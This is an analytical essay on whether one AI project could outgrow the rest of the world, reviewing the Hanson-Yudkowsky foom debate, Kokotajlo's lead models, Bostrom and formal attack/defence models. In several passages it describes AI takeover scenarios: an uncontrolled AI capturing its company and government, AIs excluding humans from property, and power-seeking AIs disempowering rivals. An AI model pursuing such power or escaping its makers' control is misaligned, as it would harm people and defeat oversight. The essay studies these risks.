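# Whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world's research and economy

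## What it means for one project to outgrow everyone else

A local takeoff is a rapid rise in AI capability that stays inside one project while the rest of the world falls behind. A project here means one organisation that develops AI under a single command, such as a company, a division of a company or a state programme, together with the AI systems it runs. Some scenarios of sudden AI takeover depend on a local takeoff. They suppose that one laboratory, or one AI system that its makers no longer control, improves faster than all outside competitors combined until nobody can stop it. If rivals kept up, a rogue system would have to contend with other AI systems nearly as strong and with governments that use them, though this would not necessarily make the situation safe.

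In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the feared end point a "decisive strategic advantage". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses his definition, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". The term describes an ability, which a project could have but never use, out of caution or scruple.

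### Speed and concentration

AI progress can be fast without one project pulling ahead of the rest. The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the 2008 debate that set out the question, has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, but he thinks one project is unlikely to leave the others behind. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, likewise lists the speed of a takeoff and its "polarity", meaning how concentrated power is, as separate factors.

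More gradual progress can also end up concentrated in one project. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered a scenario in which AI progress is continuous and spread over many projects, like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He argued that a power thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. At the faster pace, a thirty-year lead shrinks to between four months and three years, and technology companies do get leads of that length. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project would end up able to take over. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later retracted the central argument for a reason related to how leads are measured.

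Speed affects concentration because it determines how much a head start matters. Katja Grace (2014) summarizes Bostrom's reasoning in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to his book. In the historical technology races he looked at, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. A lead of months hardly matters if AI takes decades to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, but if that takes days, the leader can finish before the next project has begun.

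### Three claims of rising strength

Someone who says that one project could "pull ahead" may mean any of three things.

In the mildest sense, a project outgrows everyone else if it stays ahead of its nearest rival. Kokotajlo's scenario requires only this. His leading project keeps its own findings secret, uses everything the rest of the world publishes, and relies on investors' money for some years. Its lead over the second-placed project can grow even while the other projects combined discover far more than it does.

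A much stronger claim is that one project produces more research than all the others combined. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's guide, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He called such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

The number depends on the project's starting budget. A project with a hundred times the budget needs a hundredth of the increase, and budgets have grown since 2014. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, puts the computing cost of one leading training run at about $500 million and mentions an OpenAI plan to spend $500 billion on infrastructure. The number also depends on what counts as "the rest of the world". Christiano had the whole economy in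 mind. If only AI research counts, a project that already does a fifth of the world's work would have to become only a little over four times as productive to overtake everyone else, provided they stood still (which they would not).

The strongest claim is that the project comes to account for more than half of world output. The one-half threshold comes from Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The argument starts from superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last and a bigger economy pulls away from a smaller one. But smaller economies can trade with each other and grow as a bloc. A country with a quarter of world output would then lose ground to a bloc with the other three quarters. A country can be sure of outgrowing the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output. The essay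 is mostly about countries, but it calls the outcome unlikely but surprisingly plausible for a single company. The main obstacle is that even a company with the best AI in the world would need factories, machines and raw materials on an enormous scale.

Having the best AI model does not establish any of the three for long, least of all the strongest. Grace points out that the copies of one AI system could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different people might control different copies and use them for different ends. Control of most technologies has been divided in this way.

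### Power without half the economy

A project might gain dangerous power while producing well under half of world output. A commenter on Grace's guide, diegocaleiro, objected to Christiano that controlling a small, well-chosen part of the economy would be enough, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that AI seemed to him better suited to production than to war. He thought others were more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to seize theirs and get away with it.

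Another route is a "decisive military advantage", which, according to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a state might get from AI far beyond human ability. The paper adds that the leading state would not necessarily get one if AI spread gradually through many economies, as industrial technology did. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the open question of whether extreme persuasion could be a non-violent route. Kokotajlo pictured a company being captured by its own AI systems and then capturing the US government from within, through AI-backed lobbying and activism, rather than fighting it.

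One reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested treating half of world output as an upper bound on what a project would need to win. Whoever controls that much can probably win by brute military force, and any cleverer strategy would require less. This seems right, but nobody has a good estimate of the lower bound. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to think it may not be very low. Being one step ahead may never give a project a decisive advantage. It might need to be at "level 30" while its competitors are at level 15. They also cite the view that military strength depends mainly on numbers of important weapons such as drones, which better software does not supply by itself. On that view, a decisive lead would have to be big enough to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents.

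### What goes into an AI system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names compute, algorithmic advances and data as three drivers of progress. Compute is the computing power available for research, training and running AI models. It requires very large numbers of specialised chips, along with buildings and electricity. Algorithmic advances are improvements in methods and data that achieve the same AI performance with less compute. For the most compute-intensive models, training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and a 2024 estimate used in the *Safety Report* puts efficiency gains at two- to sixfold a year.

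Researchers develop new methods largely by running experiments. Experiments also use compute, and research and development accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending. AI tools now routinely write training code and generate training data, so AI already does part of the work of AI research.

These inputs spread differently. A chip does one job at a time for whoever controls it, while a known method works for anyone who has the chips to run it.

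Developers build a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. Each run of the finished model, called inference, also takes compute, and "reasoning" models use more because they work through intermediate steps before they answer.

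Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, and its maker cannot recall them after release. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. A maker can also reserve a model for its own staff, and outsiders know little about such models.

Even if a model is closed, selling access to it can let other developers copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Some researchers have distilled models with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation helps followers more than leaders because it needs an existing model to learn from, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art.

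### Two ways to measure a lead

A lead in time is how long a follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A lead in capability is how much more the leader can do than the follower at the same moment. The two leads can change quite differently.

Suppose two projects follow the same path, but one starts a year after the other. The leader's capability begins at 10 on some scale and doubles every year. After one year the leader is at 20 and the follower at 10, and after three years they are at 80 and 40. The gap between them has grown from 10 points to 40, although the leader is still one year ahead and twice as capable.

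If progress accelerates, so that the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six and the one after that three, the leader reaches 80 after 21 months. The follower is then nine months into its own first doubling and still below 20. It is still only a year behind, but the leader is more than four times as capable, and the ratio is rising fast.

A steady gap of some months between the leading AI companies and their followers is less reassuring if progress is about to speed up. But faster progress also has an opposite effect, which Kokotajlo missed in 2019. He assumed that a given stock of unshared ideas would always put a project the same number of years ahead. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a leader needs ten times as many unshared ideas to keep the same lead in years. When most progress comes from public work that all projects can use, a faster general pace shrinks the leader's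 lead in time, even if its lead in ideas grows a little.

### What pulls each way

Secrecy favours a local takeoff, since a project that publishes and sells nothing gives its rivals less to copy. Self-improvement also favours one, because if a project's AI systems do useful AI research, a better system helps produce the next one sooner. Some researchers expect this loop to end in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace without needing more chips. A visible leader may also attract a larger share of talent and investment.

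Diffusion, however, makes it harder for one project to outgrow the rest. It is the spread of methods and technology from their originator to others through publication, sale, copying, staff moves or theft. In a short forum post, Whitfill imagines that OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower, a competitor that matches the leader's results soon afterwards and usually at lower cost, could then use GPT-8 to train a GPT-9 without having paid to develop the models in between. OpenAI could prevent this by keeping GPT-8 to itself, but it would then give up sales revenue that it could spend on chips.

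Dependence on suppliers also slows a single project's growth. Forethought notes that no country could make advanced semiconductors alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity, because essential steps of production take place in different countries. A single company is in an even weaker position, and its suppliers can also sell to its rivals.

Selling AI to others may sometimes extend the leader's lead rather than help rivals catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions and finds two robust patterns. In one, diffusion and the slow adjustment of capital erode an early lead. In the other, feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead compounds into dominance. An intelligence explosion is enough to produce the second pattern but is not necessary,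 because a leader that deploys its AI widely can learn from its use and reinvest the earnings in hardware. The model concerns economies and assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, so it applies only loosely to a single company.

Several kinds of evidence bear on which of these forces is stronger. Formal models calculate what would happen if, for example, a project kept a given share of its discoveries secret, but their results are only as reliable as such assumptions. Economists have measured how innovations spread from the firms that made them, though those firms relied on human inventors. Comparisons of released AI models show how far followers trail the leaders, but leave out whatever the leaders keep for internal use. Other evidence includes records of copying, hiring and theft at AI companies; figures on who has the computing power and how they divide it between research and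 customers; studies of the supply of chips, electricity and factories; and early findings on whether AI speeds up research more inside the company that makes it than outside.

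## The 2008 argument over whether improvements stay inside one project

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one AI could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky worked on AI theory at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which then hoped to build a self-improving AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains their posts, the transcript of a live debate they held in 2011 and some later pieces.

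Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, with almost unprecedented effects, and that growth afterwards could be very fast. But Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together, while Yudkowsky expected a "foom", in which a single AI improves itself from obscurity to overwhelming superiority within weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky said his argument would hold equally well if the foom took two years. Hanson put the chance of one hand-coded AI making such a jump below 1%, and Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Towards the end of the debate, Hanson wrote that the "real sticking point" seemed to be locality, meaning whether the gains stay in one place.

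### Hanson's case for growing together

Hanson opened with "Fund UberTool?", which imagines a company, UberTool Corp, that has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. The company plans to keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its toolmakers more productive, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

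The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had the right idea years early and a skilled team to pursue it, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson argued that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because better computer tools left their users' brains unchanged, whereas an AI could use its output directly to make itself a better designer.

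Hanson had made a broader version of the argument nine years earlier, in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999). He observed that futurists like to imagine things that need little from the rest of the world, such as self-sufficient space colonies or small factories that can make anything. He suspected this came from a bias left over from life in small tribes. The worldwide division of labour made people rich, and in the past isolated regions grew more slowly. Chipmakers, for instance, find it harder each time to shrink their chips further, and growth in the rest of the world helps pay for the extra research. For a small group to take off alone, progress in its technology would have to depend only on advances in that same area, which the group could keep producing at will. That progress would also have to be enough to take over the world. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

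This is a good argument against cutting oneself off, but a secretive project, like the leading one in Kokotajlo's scenario, can still use whatever others publish. UberTool planned only to withhold its own ideas, whereas isolated regions also had little access to other people's, so their poor record is weaker evidence about UberTool's plan.

In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Information leaks, shared standards and a need for each other's inputs keep competitors close together. Gaps widen when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when one win makes the next one easier. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while farming and industry spread their gains much more evenly. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted every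 item on the list and added a few, including how differently the competitors are designed and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. The two largely agreed about which factors mattered but disagreed about how large each would be for AI.

In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson also worried that expecting a decisive lead could help bring one about. If developers believe their rivals want total victory, they will share nothing and avoid depending on anyone. He conceded that a group could gain enormous wealth if computers were already cheap and it alone made the last breakthrough needed to copy human brains into software. He still hoped firms would seek ordinary profits and let themselves depend on one another.

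Yudkowsky replied that expectations decide the outcome only in a middling case. If progress is smooth enough, no project pulls far ahead, even if none of them share. In the middling case, progress is somewhat steep, and sharing keeps the leader from dominating. But progress may also contain cliffs, where one more discovery lets its owner take over regardless of what everyone shared beforehand. A participant might also stop sharing its own advances while still following everyone else's. He thought nanotechnology, manufacturing with atomic precision, was probably the middling case and that AI had cliffs.

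### Why Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay put

His main argument for locality is in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". He began by describing what he took to be Hanson's view, though he warned that he might have it wrong. In this view, there are many AI systems, each competent in its own field and none better than a human all round. They trade knowledge and skills, and improve together with the economry around them.

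Yudkowsky began by doubting that there would be many specialised systems. Each human skill depends on a great deal of shared machinery in the brain, so he compared human-level skill in only one field to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. A chess program can win by inhuman, specialised means, but an AI that could do research in biology would probably need a general mind, which could then learn many other jobs.

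He then argued that AI systems would find it hard to trade "cognitive content", meaning what a system has learned and worked out for itself rather than the raw data it learned from. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, and each builds further thoughts on its own concept of the apple, those thoughts are in effect written in different languages, even if the two run identical code. The problem is much worse if their designs differ. Programmers in 2008 could get a database of chess games, but they could not buy a ready-made understanding of chess and plug it into a new program. It was easier to redo the learning from examples, and cheaper computing would make this easier still.

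The same barrier applied to improvements in code. An AI can change its own program far more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different program. If so, each improvement helps produce the next one in the same system, and the compounding gains stay there.

Yudkowsky allowed that systems from the same family might be built to exchange content, and that sufficiently sophisticated minds might sell each other abstract insights, such as a new general algorithm. But a mind that could understand and use such an insight would already be able to do AI theory, and he expected the takeoff to have started by then.

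Hanson answered in "Shared AI Wins" that almost every new technology begins in a wide variety of styles and then converges. He argued that academic visionaries pursue incompatible designs, but commercial developers try much harder to follow standards and share sources, because loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that pool their improvements. On this view, the variety Yudkowsky saw at AI conferences showed only that the field was young.

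### What a fast mind gains from slow ones

Yudkowsky thought that even if he was wrong and AI systems did trade freely with each other, humans would still be in trouble, because the AIs would have little reason to trade with them.

Economists' standard reply to this kind of worry is David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, provided that they differ in what they are relatively good at. Suppose an AI can do 1,000 analyses or 1,000 routine records in an hour, and a person can do one analysis or four records. If the person spends an hour on four records and trades them to the AI for two analyses, the person gets twice as many analyses as they could have done alone. The AI gains too, because it spends 7.2 seconds on the analyses and saves the 14.4 seconds that the records would have taken.

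But the example leaves out the time needed to arrange the trade. If the AI needs more than about eleven seconds to explain the job and check the result, no price makes the trade worthwhile for both sides. Yudkowsky made this point. He called Ricardo's law the theorem that unemployment should not exist, and blamed actual unemployment on transaction costs such as taxes, minimum wages, training, supervision and above all lack of trust. He argued that a mind running at roughly computer speed would not spend a "subjective year" explaining an idea to a human, only to get a slow and probably wrong answer. Humans would be like a country where nobody can invest or adopt new technology.

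Transaction costs matter more as the speed gap between AI systems and people grows. This seems right for labour, but it supports a local takeoff less than one might think. It implies that people may lose economic importance to AI systems in general, but not that one project will beat the others, since the others would have fast AI systems too. People can also offer more than their labour. Someone who owns a power station or a chip factory has something worth buying however slowly they think.

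Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether humans would be able to keep what they owned. Hanson argued that AI systems would need property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would hesitate to undermine these by taking humans' property. Yudkowsky thought the AIs could easily coordinate to exclude humans, who would be slow and defenceless, from the system of property rights.

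### A few large insights or many small ones

Even if a project could keep its gains to itself, it would need to make enough of them. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small features that can be added piece by piece. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers share both standards and content, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead. A local foom would need many powerful architectural insights in quick succession. In "Wrapping Up" he imagined twenty of them, each doubling a system's effectiveness. Together they would make it about a million times more effective, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take a system from unimportance to control of the world. Yudkowsky disputed how much improvement was needed. He thought that once some years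 of work had brought an AI to a critical point, it would need only two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it could build nanotechnology.

Each had an account of human origins that fit his position. Yudkowsky noted that a chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the volume of a human's, yet four chimps together cannot match one human. He concluded that a modest change in design must have made an enormous difference. Hanson thought the key human advantage was culture, which let people accumulate insights from one another, and that no big change in brain architecture was needed to explain it. If Hanson is right, the best-known example of a sudden leap in intelligence came from better sharing of knowledge.

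*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast the dispute as one about returns on reinvestment and illustrated it with a nuclear pile. In a pile, *k* is roughly the number of new neutrons each neutron produces by causing fissions. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows by itself if *k* is above one. The first pile with self-sustaining growth, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons was released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had given a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

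For AI, *k* stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky described three cases:

- If *k* is below one, each further gain takes exponentially more effort, and self-improvement fizzles out.
- If *k* is slightly above one, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
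- If *k* is well above one and reinvestment is quick, an AI can rewrite its software or get hold of more servers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

*k* can be different for a single project and for the world. Suppose that each improvement leads to 1.5 further improvements worldwide, but the project that made it produces only a tenth of them. Then *k* is 1.5 for the world and 0.15 for the project, so progress would die out in the project on its own while the world as a whole took off. Yudkowsky had described Hanson's position similarly in 2011, saying that in Hanson's view any given pile is only a small fraction of all the thinking that goes into AI. A local takeoff therefore requires both a large return on AI research and a project that captures enough of that return.

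Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, and one question was how much a small advantage matters. Carl Shulman, who had contributed guest posts in 2008, had suggested that a firm whose brain emulations ran 10% faster than its rivals' would soon control the market. Yudkowsky conceded that this would probably not happen in practice. He recalled a study that found fivefold differences in productivity between factories, with the weaker ones taking ten years to go out of business. The audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson's by 33 to 32 afterwards.

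Hanson has since put more weight on the historical record. In a 2013 post he pointed out that the overall growth rate of human capacities had jumped only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and that the gains had spread more equally each time. He called this a useful but weak guide. Yudkowsky objected to such arguments because everyone has a favourite analogy and there is no limit to the number available.

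In 2019 Hanson explained to the research group AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, why he did not expect progress to be "lumpy", that is, to come in a few large jumps. Citations are one of the better measures of lumpiness, he said, and in every academic field the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotive rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the gain. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, was a lump, but he thought it was no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

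I do not think this evidence reaches quite as far as the question of locality. Citations count the influence of work that somebody chose to publish. The locomotive record follows the best engine from any maker, and it would look equally smooth if a single maker had built every one of them. Both are evidence against a sudden jump, but a project could also pull ahead through many small improvements that it kept to itself. (Hanson told AI Impacts that AI was probably at least a century away. That now looks much too long, though his claim about lumpiness does not depend on it.)

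### How the premises have fared

Hanson was right that AI designs would converge. Developers have largely settled on neural networks, and to a great extent on one design, the transformer, which works for text, images and speech. An improvement to the transformer can help nearly everyone in the field. Yudkowsky had said that the barrier to sharing improvements between projects would hold unless conditions changed drastically, which they did.

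Yudkowsky's narrower claim about learned content has held up better. Developers reuse parts of trained networks, for example by joining a language model to one that processes images. They can sometimes combine two models by averaging their weights, but this generally requires that the models share a starting point and early training. Developers cannot simply transfer what one language model has learned to another that was trained separately. They still mostly train new models from scratch, much as he would have expected.

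However, rivals do not need to trade pieces of a mind if they can learn the method or copy the whole system. Published methods, distillation and open-weight models all spread abilities without translating a system's internal concepts. Yudkowsky himself noted in 2008 that more than one actor can in principle use a good design. The remaining barrier is mostly secrecy, which a project has to maintain, whereas incompatible designs would have protected its lead without any effort. Convergence even makes a leak more damaging to the leader, because rivals can use what they learn without rebuilding their systems around it.

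Hanson's expectation of many specialised systems has held up poorly. In 2008 he admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a database by hand, and in 2019 he still thought that intelligence depended mainly on having many tools, none of them fully general. Today one general model can write code, translate and answer medical questions, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's point about toasters. Hanson was right that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage", since developers train these models on a large share of everything people have written. But he expected the need for content to make developers depend on one another, whereas a single company can collect most of that heritage by itself.

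The high cost of AI fits poorly with both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. Leading training runs are now so expensive that only a few projects can compete, and each does a much larger share of the field's work than Hanson's large community of developers would suggest. More of each project's improvements therefore help its own later work. But Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996, and the project he worried about could start unnoticed in a basement. A project that fills data centres is hard to overlook, and it depends on other people for chips and electricity.

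In 2023 a reader reviewed the whole debate and scored its incidental predictions by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by events. Yudkowsky won on Cyc and, by a smaller margin, on AI coming before brain emulation. Hanson won on the exchange of content, the exchange of improved algorithms and the importance of computing power. On the last point, the computing used in training had doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. The scorer put Hanson slightly ahead overall but thought other weightings could produce a tie.

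Some predictions were too vague to judge. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human Go players without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that accumulated human knowledge matters little. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools to improve quickly. DeepMind's system for StarCraft II, a more complicated game, did start by learning from human games, and language models rely far more heavily on human writing.

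Other readers objected to the scoring. Some would have given Yudkowsky the point about content, because developers so rarely reuse old models. Another thought the scoring favored Hanson too much, because his praise for Cyc suggested that a simple learning method with a lot of computing power should never have worked. One reader also noted that a laptop can run a capable language model once somebody has trained it, so perhaps thinking takes little computing power and only finding the right program takes a lot. The scorer answered that models of that size are much weaker than the best ones, and that a laptop cannot train them.

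None of the scored predictions was about the foom itself. Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI, so events before then can test their premises but not their conclusions. One reviewer went further and suggested that a prediction may never have been a forecast if people still cannot agree on how it turned out.

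## Models of secrecy and head starts

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about how one project might get ahead. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers what a given head start would be worth by comparing the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between competitors. The comparison gives a fairly clear answer if the takeoff lasts days or decades.

Takeoffs of months or years are harder to judge, because the takeoff and the gap between projects are then about equally long. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thought a gap shorter than the takeoff could still be enough. If progress accelerates, a second project may start its takeoff before the first has finished and still be far behind when the first reaches superintelligence. He also thought a follower who watched the leader closely might need months to switch to its approach. One reader of the summary doubted this, since anyone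 with the leader's code could just run it. Another replied that followers may be slow to accept that their own approach has lost, and that the code may suit only the leader's hardware.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, put a similar comparison into a formula, and the length of the takeoff dropped out of it. They imagined two power-seeking AI systems. The first takes a time *T* to go through its takeoff and a further time *A* to prepare and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower its rival. The second starts later by a lag *L*, also needs *T* for its takeoff, and then needs *D* to prepare a defence. The first system wins if

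*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, which is the same as *A* < *L* + *D*.

In one example, the lag averages 60 units of time, an attack takes about 6 and a defence about 3, and the first system almost certainly wins. If the lag is 15 and an attack takes 30, with the same defence time, the first system's chance of winning is about 0.3%.

*T* cancels only on the assumption that it is the same for both systems, and a general speed-up can still matter through the other three quantities. Suppose the leader's attack takes 12 months, the rival's defence takes 6 and the rival starts 4 months behind. The rival is ready after 10 months, which is in time. If attack and defence both become ten times faster but the lag stays at 4 months, the attack comes after 1.2 months and the rival is ready only after 4.6. If the lag also shrinks tenfold, the rival is ready after one month and survives. So faster progress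 helps the leader only if its lead in time shrinks by a smaller factor than the attack and defence times.

### Staying ahead of a world that discovers more

Kokotajlo's 2019 model was a response to the claim that one project could pull ahead only by innovating faster than everyone else combined. In the model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them secret. A project can use all published discoveries and its own secret ones, but not the secret discoveries of other projects.

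Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas. The leader has 50 secret ones, its nearest rival has 20, and a hundred smaller projects have 10 each. The leader can use 1,050 ideas. The other projects hold 1,020 secrets between them, but because they don't share them, none can use more than 1,020 ideas, counting the public ones. If having more ideas also speeds up research, the leader adds secret ideas slightly faster than its rival does.

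He used military history to estimate how big a lead would have to be. He borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which a player who is 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Fighter planes could shoot down planes thirty years older until their ammunition ran out. Any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had let it. From these comparisons, he thought a thirty-year lead would have been enough, which is equivalent to 0.3 to 3 years if progress is 10 to 100 times faster.

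These are an amateur's guesses, as he said himself. Some readers objected that the oil wells and factories of 1910 could not have kept a 1939 army moving for long, but he thought Germany would have conquered western Europe before its supplies ran out.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons is a better test because it happened. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make its first bomb. Kokotajlo used this to show that a project can stay some years ahead even when it leaks. But the United States did not take over the world in that time. One reader of Grace's guide thought it could have done so by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The United States had only a few bombs at first, and a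 lead in knowledge is less useful until someone has built the weapons.

Kokotajlo did not expect leaks to become 10 to 100 times faster along with research, since projects would still consist of people working in ordinary institutions. England had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thought that a whole economy leaks far more than one project does, and that England's had decades to do so. He also did not expect investors to become much less patient, as DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company.

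He imagined that the leading companies would "go quiet" early in the takeoff, and that a one-year lead would narrow to six months by the middle of it. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years at the industrial pace. His own factor of 10 to 100 gives only 5 to 50 years, so even by his original reasoning the low end is well under thirty years.

### Why faster progress shrinks a lead

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A lead in time is roughly the number of ideas the follower lacks divided by the number it gains each year. If a follower has to rediscover 30 hoarded ideas and finds 10 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If it finds 100 a year, the lead is only 0.3 years. In 2019 he had assumed that faster progress would shrink the *necessary* lead but not the *actual* lead.

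The table applies his rule that thirty years is enough at the industrial pace, which it sets for illustration at 10 ideas a year.

| Ideas the follower gains per year | Lead from a hoard of 30 | Lead needed | Hoard needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 30 years | 300 |
| 100 | 0.3 years | 3 years | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 years (11 days) | 0.3 years | 300 |

The leader needs 300 hoarded ideas at every speed. One reader asked whether the ability to take over might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo thought this might well be a better way to set up the model, though he had no data to confirm it. Either way, faster progress does not reduce the number of ideas the leader needs, and the leader has to make its hoard ten times bigger.

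Whether it can do so depends on how much the others share. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, and each discovers ideas in proportion to those it already has, the gap grows as fast as the pace of research. A follower that was 30 ideas behind when it found 10 a year is 300 behind when it finds 100 a year, so the leader is still three years ahead. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. His original argument works in this case, because a three-year lead is enough at ten times the industrial pace.

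The result is very different if 90% of the leader's new ideas are public. Suppose both projects can use 1,000 public ideas and the leader has 30 more. The pace then rises to about 100 new ideas a year for each project, of which 90 are public. With 3% more ideas to work with, the leader finds 10.3 of its own each year while the follower finds 10. The gap grows by about a third of an idea a year, but the follower now needs less than four months to reach the leader's current total. In the car analogy, a strong wind pushes both cars equally. Kokotajlo wrote that keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a lead from three years to thirty during the 20th century.

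He gave up the original argument but still thought a decisive lead was possible. He suggested that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to gain one. He gave no calculation, but the model allows a rough check. Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year. The leader makes 30 of them and keeps them secret, while everyone else publishes. A follower that discovers nothing itself gains 70 ideas a year and falls 30 further behind, so the leader's lead grows by 30/70 of a year, or about five months, every year. At 100 times the industrial pace, the leader would need a lead of 0.3 years, which would take about eight months to build. At ten times the pace, it would need a three-year lead, which would take seven years.

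A strong rival makes this much slower. If the second-placed project makes 20 of the 100 discoveries and hoards them too, it falls only 10 ideas behind each year, and both waiting times triple. So 30% may be enough when progress is extremely fast or no rival comes close, but otherwise it looks too low. (The calculation holds the pace constant and ignores the extra speed that a bigger hoard gives the leader.)

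### What hoarding earns and what it costs

Kokotajlo listed several forces that could lengthen a lead. Only the leader can use the innovations it hoards. Big companies often slow their competitors down, for example by lobbying for rules that keep newcomers out. A project known to be ahead attracts talent and investment more easily. Success may also lead to more success, as when a product with more users collects more data.

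He listed fewer forces that shorten a lead. A project that does not sell its innovations gives up income, and projects that do sell may outcompete it. Its ideas also get out through spies, hackers, leaks and defecting staff. In his review he added that leads shrink automatically as general progress speeds up, and he thought the forces that lengthen a lead would have to be very strong to overcome this.

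However, secrecy weakens some of the forces that lengthen a lead. A project that keeps its AI for itself collects no data from customers, and outsiders may not know that it is ahead. It can avoid part of this problem by selling the use of a system while hiding how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

Secrecy also changes which projects are likely to win. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom compared a race in which everyone shares with one in which nobody does. If all projects build on shared work and the winner is whoever adds the last missing insight, a project's chance of winning is roughly proportional to its size. If nobody shares, each project has to make every discovery itself, so a large project's advantage is more than proportional to its size.

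Suppose one project is twice the size of its only rival and makes random discoveries twice as often on average. If only one insight is missing, the larger project finds it first 67% of the time. If each project must find ten insights by itself, the larger one finishes first about 94% of the time, because luck matters less over many discoveries. General secrecy should therefore help projects that are already big, and hurt the small team in a basement that Yudkowsky worried about in 2008.

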